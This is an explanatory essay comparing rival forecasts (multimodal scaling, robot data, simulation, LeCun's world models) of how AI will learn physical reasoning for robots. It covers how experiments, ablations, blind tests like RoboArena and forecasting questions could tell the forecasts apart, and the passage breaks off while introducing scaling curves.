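# Observations That Would Tell Apart Rival Forecasts of Physical Reasoning in AI

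## Four forecasts of how machines will learn to handle the physical world

Physical reasoning is the ability to judge how objects, spaces and forces behave, and to choose actions that work. People use it to pack a suitcase or carry a full cup upstairs. Machines have long been worse at it than at chess or algebra, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Many AI researchers expect the gap to close, but they disagree about what will close it.

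The multimodal-scaling forecast is that most of the progress will come from larger general models trained on text, images and video. The robot-data forecast is that machines lack recordings of physical action, by robots or by people, and that more of them will be enough. The simulation forecast is that varied virtual worlds can replace most real-world recordings. The new-architecture forecast, whose best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that today's designs will stop improving whatever data they get, and that machines need models built to predict how the world will change.

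### What tidying a room takes

Suppose someone asks a robot to tidy a living room it has never entered. A mug stands half under a cushion, and toy bricks cover the rug. The robot has to see where the mug is, which way the handle points and whether its arm can reach the mug without catching the lamp. Researchers call this spatial reasoning, and it covers position, distance, direction and viewpoint. The robot also has to predict the effects of its actions, for instance that pulling the cushion away will tip the mug. It has to plan to pick up the mug before the cushion, and to take mugs to the kitchen and bricks to the toy box. It also has to control contact, which means gripping the mug firmly enough to hold it, noticing if it slips and correcting the grip before it falls.

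A system can manage some of this and fail at the rest. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a robot had to stack bowls that were wider than its gripper could open, so it could lift one only by pinching the side wall. Every model tested got as far as pinching the wall. But the wall was so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The only reliable check was to try lifting, and the weaker models often misread the gripper and let go of bowls they already held.

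Failures like these are hard to diagnose. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, sometimes got the lift height or approach angle wrong when it seemed to have read the task correctly. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) reports a similar gap between understanding and execution in four models. The cause might be missing physical knowledge, poor perception or the way the researchers connected the model to the robot. Zhang and colleagues say their observations cannot distinguish between these.

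Contact control must also be fast. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that a household robot must reason accurately about space and make decisions as fast as its surroundings change. The robotics company Generalist calls the quick, reactive part of this skill "physical commonsense", an intuition for physics that has become reflex. Much of the disagreement is about whether a general model can acquire this intuition or do without it.

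### How the different systems learn

A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. The forecasts differ on which training method will produce a good one.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a general model that takes in images and text and produces text, like those behind chatbots that accept pictures. Training starts with text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that did come next. To add sight, developers cut each picture into small squares, turn each square into a list of numbers in the same form the network uses for tokens, and train on pictures and text together. They then train the network further on example answers written by people and on people's ratings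 of its own answers. None of this training requires data on robot movements.

Such a model can still run a robot, because text can contain coordinates. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to connect a general model to a robot. In the first, the model plans and leaves movement to ready-made tools or to code that it writes. In the second, it plans and hands over to a separate learned policy. In the third, it produces the movements itself. It takes in camera images and the robot's current position, then writes down where the gripper should go next. Geometric software called inverse kinematics works out the joint angles, the arm moves, and the model receives new images. Zhang and colleagues call the third method "LLM as policy", where LLM stands for large language model, a term that now usually includes models that can process images. They use the label only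 if no learned policy sits between the model and the robot, and nobody has trained the model further for the robot or the task.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) does learn from movement. Its raw material is the demonstration, one recorded example of a task. Typically a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer logs the images, the instruction and the robot's motion. Developers take a finished VLM and continue its training on many demonstrations, until it reproduces the movement that followed each view. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, treat such a policy as a probability distribution over movements, given what the robot observes. In simplified notation:

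$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_H \mid I, \ell, q)$$

The inputs, to the right of the bar, are the camera images $I$, the instruction $\ell$ and the robot's readings of its own joints $q$. The output is a batch of the next $H$ movements, $a_1$ to $a_H$. With a batch of eight, the robot looks, makes eight small movements and looks again. Small errors then compound more slowly than if it chose each movement separately. RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, was the first VLA, and it expressed its movements as text tokens. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares its place in robotics to GPT-3's among language models. Most leading VLAs now have a separate component that generates smooth, continuous motion.

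A policy trained in a simulator can have exactly the same design, inputs and outputs, but learn from demonstrations made by software. *MolmoBot* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), introduced policies trained this way. A program builds a virtual room, puts objects in it and generates an expert run of the task in a physics simulator. It varies the objects, textures, lighting, camera positions and dynamics between runs, which roboticists call domain randomisation. The policy learns to copy the expert runs from ordinary colour images, although the simulator could have supplied exact depth. Simulators can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which the virtual robot tries movements for itself and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

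A world model takes the present state and a proposed action and predicts the state that will follow. Developers train it on recorded sequences, correcting it wherever its prediction differs from what happened next. Because the model only predicts, a planner is needed to choose actions. The planner proposes sequences of actions, runs each one through the model, and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. A hybrid, the world action model (WAM), predicts future observations and robot movements together. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) traces WAMs to video generators and vision-language-action models (VLAs) to vision-language models (VLMs).

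People in every camp use "zero-shot" to mean success without training on whatever is new, but they differ on what is new. Ai2 uses it for a policy that works on real robots with unfamiliar objects and surroundings after practising the same types of task in simulation. Generalist's goal is "fully zero-shot robotics", where the entire category of task is new to the robot. Zhang and colleagues mean that Astra had no robot training for the evaluation and was given no demonstration. A zero-shot claim is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the home, the object, the task or the robot was new.

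### Larger general models

The multimodal-scaling forecast gained most of its present following in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it an early push in June. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had Claude connect to a four-legged robot and program it, and found it far faster than teams of employees had been ten months earlier. They attributed this to "much more general scaling" rather than any special effort in robotics. Then Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reported that an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes, and it painted the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image.

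Phillip Isola of MIT had put the academic case a few days after Astra's release. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, describes the general model as a puppeteer, which uses a robot much as it would use a calculator or a web browser. He lists the standard objections, that such models are too slow, poor at spatial reasoning and short on causal and physical understanding (he attributes the last to LeCun), and thinks all of them have begun to weaken. None of these people set the argument out as premises, but together with the research papers of that autumn it comes to this:

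1. Training on text, images and video teaches a model a great deal about objects, places and purposes, on a scale that robot recordings alone could match only at great cost.
2. An unfamiliar room tests mainly this general knowledge, plus the ability to recover when something goes wrong.
3. Once a model can work out where the gripper should go, ordinary software can take care of the motion.
4. General models keep getting better at all of this without robot training, so their remaining faults of speed and precision will shrink too.

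*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) states the premise about scale in almost those terms: the variety of the collected robot data limits how far a VLA can generalise, and general pretraining has no such limit. Wu and colleagues offer some support for the claim that ordinary software can handle the motion, since the model they studied seemed to depend more on judging target positions than on generating joint movements. The whole argument draws on Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods exploiting growing computing power tend in the end to beat methods built around human expertise. Leet and colleagues borrow the phrase for their title, but they conclude only that general models may become competitive with specialised robot policies in performance, speed and cost.

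Others are less guarded. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has made one of the few dated predictions in this dispute. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reported in October that he thinks robots might tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that GPT-7, which he expects in 2027, may solve the problem of AI in robots outright. He sells robot bodies, so he would gain if the AI to run them came ready-made. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026), published in November, forecasts that if the pace since September holds, the best system will within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Playground's own index now ranks LLMs first and second among robot policies.

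I find the step about ordinary software the easiest to doubt.

In Leet and colleagues' set-up, a command for one arm consists of three numbers for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper opens, but none for force. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated in July, in *Claude plays robotics*, that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested managed fewer than one. They also expected later models to do better. Isola concedes that LLM-controlled robots remain slower and less capable than dedicated systems, but suspects that these limits can be overcome. If he is right, the change could come quickly, because any robot with an internet connection could gain a capable controller through a software update.

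### More recorded action

Generalist, Figure and Physical Intelligence have built their businesses on the opposite view of contact. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, puts it most bluntly. In Figure's *Introducing Index*, the announcement of an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work, one heading reads "Generalization is a Data Problem", and the company says that the data a general-purpose robot needs does not exist on the internet. The case runs roughly as follows:

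1. Handling things well depends on reactions and timing that written text and ordinary internet video mostly leave out.
2. Learned systems improve with more, and more varied, examples of the thing they have to do, and robots are no exception.
3. The shortage of such examples is temporary, because companies can now record physical work on a very large scale.
4. A policy that has learned from enough varied action will need little new data for the next task, and eventually none.

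Generalist says it has already shown scaling laws in robotics, meaning a regular improvement in performance as training grows. Its model GEN-1 learned from over half a million hours of physical interaction, about fifty times the roughly 10,000 hours that Kadam and Parsa give for π0, Physical Intelligence's first model. Figure's app takes in 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that rate, uploads would pass half a million hours in twelve days, before filtering for quality and duplicates.

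Physical Intelligence argues for generality by comparison with language models, which overtook specialised software at its own tasks because they were trained broadly. The company expects a robot policy with similarly broad experience to learn new skills from modest amounts of data. Generalist describes a similar milestone of success rates above 99% across many tasks, with about one hour of robot data for each. It gives no date, so this is more a target than a prediction.

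The three companies disagree about what the general models contribute. Physical Intelligence starts from a vision-language model. Generalist trains about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch and calls vision-language training a "crutch" that was useful while robot data was scarce. If that is correct, the multimodal-scaling camp has mistaken a temporary aid for the main ingredient. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* explains that the company wants reflexes and physical commonsense to come directly from raw interaction, in a model that thinks and acts at the same time.

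Figure's bet carries a different risk, because a video of someone screwing a lid onto a jar shows where the hands go but not how hard they press, and a robot's hands differ from a person's. Physical Intelligence published work in December 2025 on how transfer from human video to robots emerges as models grow. The robot-data forecast depends on strong transfer, because recording people is much cheaper than recording robots.

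### Simulated worlds

Ai2 starts from the price of real demonstrations. Google's RT-1, a forerunner of RT-2, needed 130,000 episodes, which human operators took 17 months to collect. DROID, a shared academic dataset, took 13 institutions and came to about 350 hours. MolmoBot's software produced 1.7 million trajectories in more than 94,000 virtual environments, and anyone with enough computing power can make more. Most laboratories that use simulation mix it with real recordings. Ai2 asked what would happen if it were the only source of robot data:

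1. Real demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, and companies often keep them private.
2. Simulated ones cost mainly computing power, and a program can vary them almost without end.
3. Policies fail on leaving the simulator chiefly because they have seen too little variety, and enough variety makes the real world look like one more variation.
4. Simulated physics is accurate enough for the contacts that matter.

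Ai2 presents the point about variety as a hypothesis and reports that policies trained this way do transfer to real robots. The premise about accurate physics is an inference, but the forecast depends on it. Variety can make up for a wrong guess about lighting or friction, because some of the random settings will be close to the true one, but it can't supply an effect that the simulator leaves out. Leet and colleagues name arm sag, calibration drift and camera parallax as physical effects that simulations may not fully capture. A defender of the forecast can answer that programmers could add each of these once they know about it. Soft objects are probably a harder test. MolmoBot's published tasks involve picking up and placing objects, opening drawers and cabinets, and pulling doors, so they would not show whether a robot could handle the jumper on the living-room chair.

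If the premises hold, progress would depend on designing better virtual worlds, and a university laboratory could compete with a company that pays thousands of people to record video in their kitchens.

### Models that predict what will happen

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company that has raised over $1 billion to build world models. He objects to what today's models learn to predict, and his objection applies equally to the other three forecasts.

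LeCun gives the argument most fully in conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). Nobody can be sure which word comes next in a sentence, but the vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every candidate a probability. Video frames have far more possible versions. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has $256^{10{,}000}$, a number with some 24,000 digits. LeCun holds that a useful probability distribution over all possible frames is mathematically intractable.

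The number of possible videos does not by itself rule out predicting them, since there are also astronomically many possible long texts, and language models handle those by predicting one token at a time. Developers have tried the same with video, cutting frames into squares and predicting those. LeCun argues that this works poorly because so much of the next frame cannot be predicted from the input. In the living room, the earlier frames do not show how the curtain is about to stir or how each fibre of the rug will catch the light. A model that must reproduce everything uses capacity on these details as well as on the mug. Early video predictors produced blurred frames because of this uncertainty. If a mug is equally likely to fall left or right, the single picture $\hat{y}$ that minimises the expected squared error $E\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2$ is the average $E[y]$, which shows a faint mug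 on each side.

His remedy is to let the network learn an abstract description that drops whatever nobody could predict, and to make the predictions there. He compares it to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and ignores the path of every molecule. The design he favours is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Planning supplies the other half of the case. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, contrasts systems that go straight from a situation to an action with systems that search for an action by predicting its consequences. In premises:

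1. Sensor data is continuous and noisy, and much of what comes next cannot be worked out from what came before.
2. Models that learn by predicting every token or pixel therefore waste effort on such detail and grasp the physical world badly.
3. Good prediction needs an abstract description that leaves the detail out.
4. Acting well in a new situation needs a search through predicted consequences, which LLM-based agents lack or perform only crudely.

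The lecture's standing challenge is to build a robot that can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can without any training for the job. LeCun says that no robot comes close. He also estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has taken in about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes of text used to train a typical LLM. This comparison is better evidence for the value of sensory data than for the need for a new design, since a multimodal model can train on video too. Comparing hours may support his case for a new design better, because Generalist's half a million hours are about thirty times a four-year-old's waking life, which makes it harder to blame a shortage of experience alone. However, a child also has touch and a brain that evolution has already shaped.

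Two replies to LeCun are worth taking seriously. The first is that diffusion models, which produce much of today's generated video, learn to turn noise into a plausible picture step by step, and can generate one sharp future without computing the probability of every possible one. This avoids the ghostly mugs, leaving LeCun with the narrower objection that predicting pixels wastes effort. The second is that a VLM controlling a robot takes in images and outputs coordinates, so it need not predict pixels at all. LeCun could answer that such a model has no way to foresee what its action will do, a claim that experiments can test.

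LeCun does not expect his own approach to succeed quickly. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. He has given no comparable date for a household robot.

### Where the forecasts overlap

Few working systems belong wholly to one camp. The models from Physical Intelligence learn from robot demonstrations, but they start as VLMs and so inherit what VLMs learn from web data. The best MolmoBot policy also starts from a VLM, so "entirely in simulation" describes only its robot training. Google develops both a reasoning VLM that plans and directs the robot (Google DeepMind, 2026) and VLAs, the latest of which Parada (2026) announced in November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Wu and colleagues got their best results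 when a VLA proposed each movement and Astra corrected it.

The categories of data also overlap, since a recording's category depends on how developers use it. A video that people film of themselves folding laundry for Figure counts as action data, even though no robot is involved, because it gives the robot a movement to copy. The same video would count as multimodal data if a frontier laboratory added it to a general model's training, and it could also teach a world model how cloth moves when a hand pulls it.

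Approaches other than LeCun's also predict the future. WAMs predict what the camera will see next, and some VLAs now predict an abstract description of coming frames, as JEPA does. But LeCun says that a world model should not be a video generator, so the success of a WAM built on a video generator would support learning by prediction in general but count against his version of it.

Generalist objects to choosing between methods and would rather ask how much of each to use. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but the forecasters still disagree about which ingredient is scarce. Figure is spending money on recordings that Ai2 thinks a simulator can replace. Generalist expects to discard the web training on which the multimodal-scaling forecast depends, and LeCun tells students who care about human-level AI not to work on LLMs. A robot that tidied the living room tomorrow might well contain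 a VLM, a library of filmed chores, some simulated practice and a predictor of what happens next, and all four camps would count it as evidence for their own forecast. Deciding between the forecasts would require knowing which of those parts the robot could have done without.

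## What makes an observation favour one forecast over another

A crux is a question whose answer would change which forecast a person believes. Most of the disagreement between the four forecasts concerns five such questions, which experiments can address. None of the forecasts' proponents has published a list of cruxes, so the links drawn here between answers and forecasts are inferences from their arguments.

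1. Does action data keep paying off as it grows? The robot-data forecast needs a yes for new rooms and objects, which is a stronger claim than a yes for more recordings of familiar ones. *What Matters* (2026), a survey of more than 200 papers on robot learning, concludes that variety keeps helping, while extra demonstrations in conditions already covered soon add little.
2. Does general pretraining transfer to control? Web images and text might teach a robot only what things are and what an instruction means. The multimodal-scaling forecast would then cover the planning in the living room but leave the grasping to someone else's data.
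3. Can simulation cover contact and clutter? If virtual practice works for a mug on a bare table but fails for one wedged under a cushion, laboratories will still need real recordings for much of the job.
4. Does predicting the future add something that more data would not? If an ordinary policy catches up with a predictive one after twice as many demonstrations, then prediction saves data, which is useful but much less than LeCun maintains.
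5. Do the last few per cent of failures yield to the same recipe? A robot that succeeds 95% of the time still drops one mug in twenty. If progress stops there whatever the developers feed it, LeCun's case gets stronger, although poor touch sensors could cause the same plateau.

Several of these forecasts could be true at once, but the usual method of weighing evidence only works if no two of them can be true together. They therefore have to give competing answers to a single question, such as "which ingredient will account for most of the improvement in unfamiliar homes by 2030?"

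### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a forecast $F_i$ after an observation $E$:

$$P(F_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F_i)\,P(F_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid F_j)\,P(F_j)}$$

Here $P(F_i)$ is the probability someone gave the forecast beforehand, and $P(E \mid F_i)$ is the probability of the observation if that forecast is right. The likelihood ratio, $P(E \mid F_1) / P(E \mid F_2)$, measures how strongly the observation favours one forecast over the other. If the ratio is 1, the observation favours neither.

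Suppose someone starts with 25% on each forecast. Observation A is that doubling the number of homes in a set of demonstrations halves a robot's failures in homes it has never entered. Observation B is that a company's new policy, built from all four ingredients, sets a record on a popular benchmark. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Forecast | Before | Probability of A | After A alone | Probability of B | After B alone |
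|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-data | 25% | 0.7 | 41% | 0.8 | 27% |
| Multimodal-scaling | 25% | 0.5 | 29% | 0.8 | 27% |
| Simulation | 25% | 0.3 | 18% | 0.7 | 23% |
| New-architecture | 25% | 0.2 | 12% | 0.7 | 23% |

After observation A, the probability of the robot-data forecast is $0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.175$ divided by the total probability of A, $0.25 \times (0.7+0.5+0.3+0.2) = 0.425$, which gives about 0.41. The likelihood ratio between the top and bottom rows is 3.5 for A but only about 1.1 for B. B's ratio is low because everyone expected somebody to set a record, even though the record might be a remarkable feat of engineering.

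If A does not occur, the same numbers imply that the robot-data forecast would fall to 13% and the new-architecture forecast would rise to 35%. Anyone who would consider a forecast more likely after a success must consider it less likely if the success doesn't happen.

A second, independent result like A would put the probability of the robot-data forecast at about 56%. But it is easy to overestimate how independent results are; for example, three videos of the same policy on the same robot are closer to one observation than to three.

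### Records, ablations and a fair race

Most leading systems resemble the policy in observation B. Their developers change the pretrained model, the component that outputs movements, the mix of data and the later rounds of training together between releases. *What Matters* calls this the problem of bundled interventions and describes the results as "existence proofs, not attributions". Synthetic data makes credit even harder to assign. When a policy learns new skills from examples made by a video generator, one reader can credit the extra data and another the world model that produced it.

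An ablation removes or changes one ingredient and keeps the rest fixed, as Figure did in testing its Helix 2.5 model. The survey's evidence table includes a particularly clear case, in which researchers kept the demonstrations the same and redesigned how a policy called OpenVLA outputs its movements. Average success on LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, a gain that more data cannot explain.

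However, how much an ablation can show depends on the test it uses. LIBERO gives each task one scene and one instruction, so a policy can pass by memorising which movement goes with which layout. Another team moved and swapped the objects, reworded the instructions and changed the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% fell to 0% when all the changes were combined, and some still made the memorised grasp after the target had been replaced with an irrelevant item. *What Matters* reports no test of whether the 20-point gain from the redesign would survive such changes.

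Ablations can also mislead when two ingredients can substitute for each other. Imagine a robot that succeeds 20% of the time with neither web pretraining nor simulated practice, 60% with either one alone, and 65% with both. Removing either one from the full system lowers success by only five points, which could suggest that neither matters, but removing both lowers it by 45. Detecting this requires testing every combination of ingredients, which means sixteen combinations for four ingredients.

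The ideal experiment would compare four training recipes on the same robot, with the same test set and equal budgets. One team would spend its budget on a larger general model, another on recorded action, a third on virtual worlds, and the last on a model that learns to predict abstract future states. The robot would need good touch sensing, or the test would be unfair to anyone whose argument depends on physical contact.

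The teams' budgets have to be compared in money, because an hour of remote control costs wages and an hour of simulation costs computing power. The organisers also have to decide whether to charge the first team for a general model that a frontier laboratory has already paid for. A household buying a robot would treat the model as free, while an economist asking which ingredient should get the next billion dollars would count the extra spending on each. The organisers should report the results both ways. They should also run the race at several budgets, because a recipe that leads at $1 million may trail at $100 million, and the forecasts are mostly about what happens as spending grows.

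LeCun's recipe is harder to test because its distinguishing feature is what the model does with its training data, whereas the other three differ in the data itself. If his team's model performed best after training on the team's own data, nobody could tell whether the design or the data was responsible. A test of the design needs two models trained on identical data, with only one learning to predict. *What Matters* proposes a small version of this test on LIBERO. Two policies would have the same capacity and demonstrations, but only one would have an added component that predicts the consequences of actions. Both would then be tested on kinds of change absent from their training. The survey rates the cost as low, and as of June 2026 it had found no published result that isolated the effect of prediction on robustness in this way.

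For the test itself, the survey sets four requirements:

- The testers vary one factor at a time, such as camera position or object placement, and report each separately.
- Some of those factors are ones that the developers could not have trained for.
- Trick trials, with nonsense instructions or swapped objects, catch policies that replay memorised movements.
- Anyone using a simulator shows how well its results match those of real robots.

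It found no published evaluation of a frontier VLA that met all of them.

An observation also needs enough trials to distinguish the forecasts. With $n$ trials, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is roughly $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, or 14 percentage points for 50 trials and 22 points for 20. *What Matters* notes that many claimed improvements are smaller than 14 points, and that tests on real robots often use only about 20 trials. By the usual standards of statistical power, telling a recipe that works 90% of the time from one that works 80% of the time takes about 200 trials of each. Four recipes would need 800 trials at each budget and for each factor the organisers want to report separately. This would be expensive, but still little compared with what these companies spend on data.

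### How good evidence gets spoiled

Most people see robots in selected videos, which can be weak evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose one forecast implies that a policy can fold a shirt six times in ten, and a rival forecast implies two times in ten. If a company films ten attempts and posts the best one, it will almost certainly have a success to post under the first forecast, and will have one 89% of the time under the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1. If the company had instead announced a single attempt in advance and shown it whatever happened, a success would have had a likelihood ratio of 3.

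*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes most robot demonstrations as short and heavily edited, and some developers speed theirs up as much as tenfold. A clip of a robot turning a key in a lock does not show whether the developer trained it on that lock or how often it failed. Physical Intelligence published both kinds of detail for a set of tasks that included this one. It had collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of these tasks, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume that a skill does not transfer to new objects or rooms unless the developer shows that it does. They give more weight to an hour of uncut footage of Figure's robot sorting packages.

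Developers who run their own tests can gain an advantage without cheating, because they know which camera position and wording suit their policy. The essay *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a different trade-off at NVIDIA, whose staff run every entry on the company's RoboLab-120 benchmark. This prevents outsiders from submitting doctored scores, but few outside models get in, and NVIDIA's newest model took first place. Ablations have a similar weakness, since the people who run them have usually invented the ingredient they are testing and seldom publish failures.

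Choosing a measure or threshold after seeing the results can subtly bias a comparison. If a team compares two equally good policies on ten independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference. It could then present that measure as the one that mattered. Teams can prevent this by naming the measure, the threshold and the number of trials before the first run.

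A forecast such as "Scaling will close most of the gap" has no date, task or success rate, so its defender can decide whether a disappointing year counts against it. In Bayesian terms, if a forecaster says that every result was about as likely as the rivals thought, no result can favour either side's forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has taken more risk than most of being proved wrong. He published dated predictions about three sets of technologies on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every New Year's Day since.

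*What Matters* also names results that would refute its own conclusions. It claims that no clever design creates skills that the training data lacks, which would be refuted if a method learned a broad range of new skills from deliberately poor data. It also claims that more demonstrations of the same kind will not cure memorisation, which would be refuted if they did. The second test would be a good one for the robot-data camp to adopt, since Figure and Generalist are already collecting data at the scale it requires.

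### Blind tests on real robots

The most developed answer to selected videos and home advantage is RoboArena (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a network of laboratories that test one another's policies. A volunteer with a standard robot arm asks a central server for two policies and receives only their network addresses, so does not know which policies they are. The volunteer arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies in turn from nearly the same starting position. The volunteer then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better and why. Because the policies run on their owners' computers, a company can enter a secret model without handing it over.

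The server turns these choices into a ranking. In the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, each policy has an ability $\theta$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

A policy with a lead of one unit wins about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues extended the formula to account for task difficulty, because a task too hard for both policies doesn't show which is better.

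Their first trial covered seven policies at seven universities, with 612 blind comparisons. After each comparison the volunteers also scored the other five policies on the same task, making 4,284 runs, and the researchers ranked the policies by average score as a reference. The ranking from the blind comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The size of this advantage is hard to interpret, because the reference ranking came from the same scenes and tasks as the blind comparisons. The blinding is a clearer strength, because three of the paper's authors had helped to develop the policy that came first, which would be a reason to discount its win in an ordinary test.

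The RoboArena paper warned that nobody had tested the system against dishonest volunteers. Volunteers who test other people's policies earn credits to have their own tested. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams later volunteered and then left many of their assigned evaluations unfinished. If they abandoned the ones that were going badly for them, the remaining results would be skewed in the same way as a video edited to remove failures. RoboArena now marks entries that are based on few tests.

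A more basic limit is that a RoboArena ranking compares finished systems. World action models and VLAs share the top places, and the essay finds no design that wins on every leaderboard it examined. It attributes the lasting success of one older policy, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, to tens of thousands of hours of good robot data. That is a plausible guess and would support the robot-data camp's view, but the ranking cannot confirm it because π0.5 differs from its rivals in many other ways. Atreya and colleagues concede that their method makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, and recommend smaller controlled tests alongside it.

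Simulation can provide some of that control. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, 2026) varies textures and object placements in virtual copies of real scenes. NVIDIA says its simulated rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. *RoboDojo* (Chen, 2026) tests policies both in simulation and on real robots.

The four-recipe race could use RoboArena's network almost unchanged, but the organisers would need to submit matched policies instead of whatever each company had ready.

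### Questions worth forecasting

Forecasters have to choose which coming events to watch. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, examines how to choose them well, using the risk of human extinction from AI as its test case. The team interviewed 21 experts and three people with strong forecasting records. They asked each for the probability of extinction, then for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, which eight skilled forecasters rated.

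Their measure, value of information, is the average amount by which learning the answer to a question $c$ would shift someone's beliefs about the final question $U$:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(c) = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Dividing by the initial uncertainty gives the share of it that the answer is expected to remove. In the worked example, observation A would remove about 5.6% of the uncertainty between the four forecasts and observation B about 0.5%. Even a good question normally removes little uncertainty by itself. The best question in the study removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, and the best of the popular questions from forecasting websites removed 0.3%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the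 interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, though the exact multiple is unreliable because there were only eight raters.

A related measure, value of discrimination, is how much two people who disagree should expect an answer to narrow their disagreement. It is negative if they should expect the answer to widen it. Another project by the institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, found that the questions most informative to people worried about AI were mostly different from those most informative to sceptics. The same may be true in robotics, where a scaling curve that would sway an engineer at Generalist might not sway LeCun, since he doubts that scaling leads to the kind of AI he wants. The essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often divide the world into different categories, so a shared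 list of questions can miss what they disagree about.

Several public forecasts about robots already have measurable thresholds. The Manifold market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* requires a robot that does at least five kinds of chore in real homes, fails no more than 5% of the time and takes no more than five times as long as a person. Traders put the chance at 52%, and later at 49%. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) lists a median date of August 2032 for a similar robot. The 302 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* gave a 26% chance to a robot cook by 2030. Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance to a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks and costs under $20,000.

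A precisely worded question can still have an unclear answer. Manifold's copy of the question requires the robot cook to make at least twenty dishes across three unfamiliar kitchens, with a failure rate of no more than 1%. A robot that really fails one dish in eight would still have about a 7% chance of making twenty without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 dishes in a row without a failure. The household market leaves such matters to its creator's discretion.

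All of these questions are about when robots will reach a standard, not how. A household robot in 2029 would count against the forecast that today's designs have stalled, unless it used a new design, but it would do little to separate the other three forecasts. A question that separates them has to specify both the result and the method, such as "Before 2029, will a policy whose only robot data came from simulation complete at least 90% of 200 tidying tasks, in homes it has never entered, in a blind test that its developer did not run?" Each added condition makes a yes more informative but less likely, and a question that will almost certainly resolve as no has little value. McCaslin and colleagues found that their interviewees tended to make this mistake, proposing dramatic events with low probabilities.

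Answering such a question also depends on developers disclosing what went into the policy. University laboratories and Ai2 usually publish this. The companies with the strongest robots often do not, so the results that attract the most attention may change the probabilities least.

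## How robot performance grows with the amount and variety of training data

A scaling curve plots a robot's performance against the amount or variety of its training data. Each of the four forecasts implies a shape for this curve, but these shapes are inferences, because no camp has committed to a slope in advance.

If the robot-data forecast is right, failures in unfamiliar rooms will keep falling as recordings of action become more plentiful and varied, and they will fall fast enough that companies can afford the data needed to eliminate the last few per cent. The multimodal-scaling forecast could still be right if more robot data reduces failures only slowly, as long as better general models lower failures at every amount of robot data. The simulation forecast is right only if training in virtual rooms reduces real failures about as much as training in real rooms does. The new-architecture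 forecast implies that today's designs will stop improving with more data while they still fail often, but that a predictive model trained on the same recordings will keep improving.

### The power law and its price

Many published curves roughly follow a power law:

$$\text{failure} = c \times N^{-\alpha}$$

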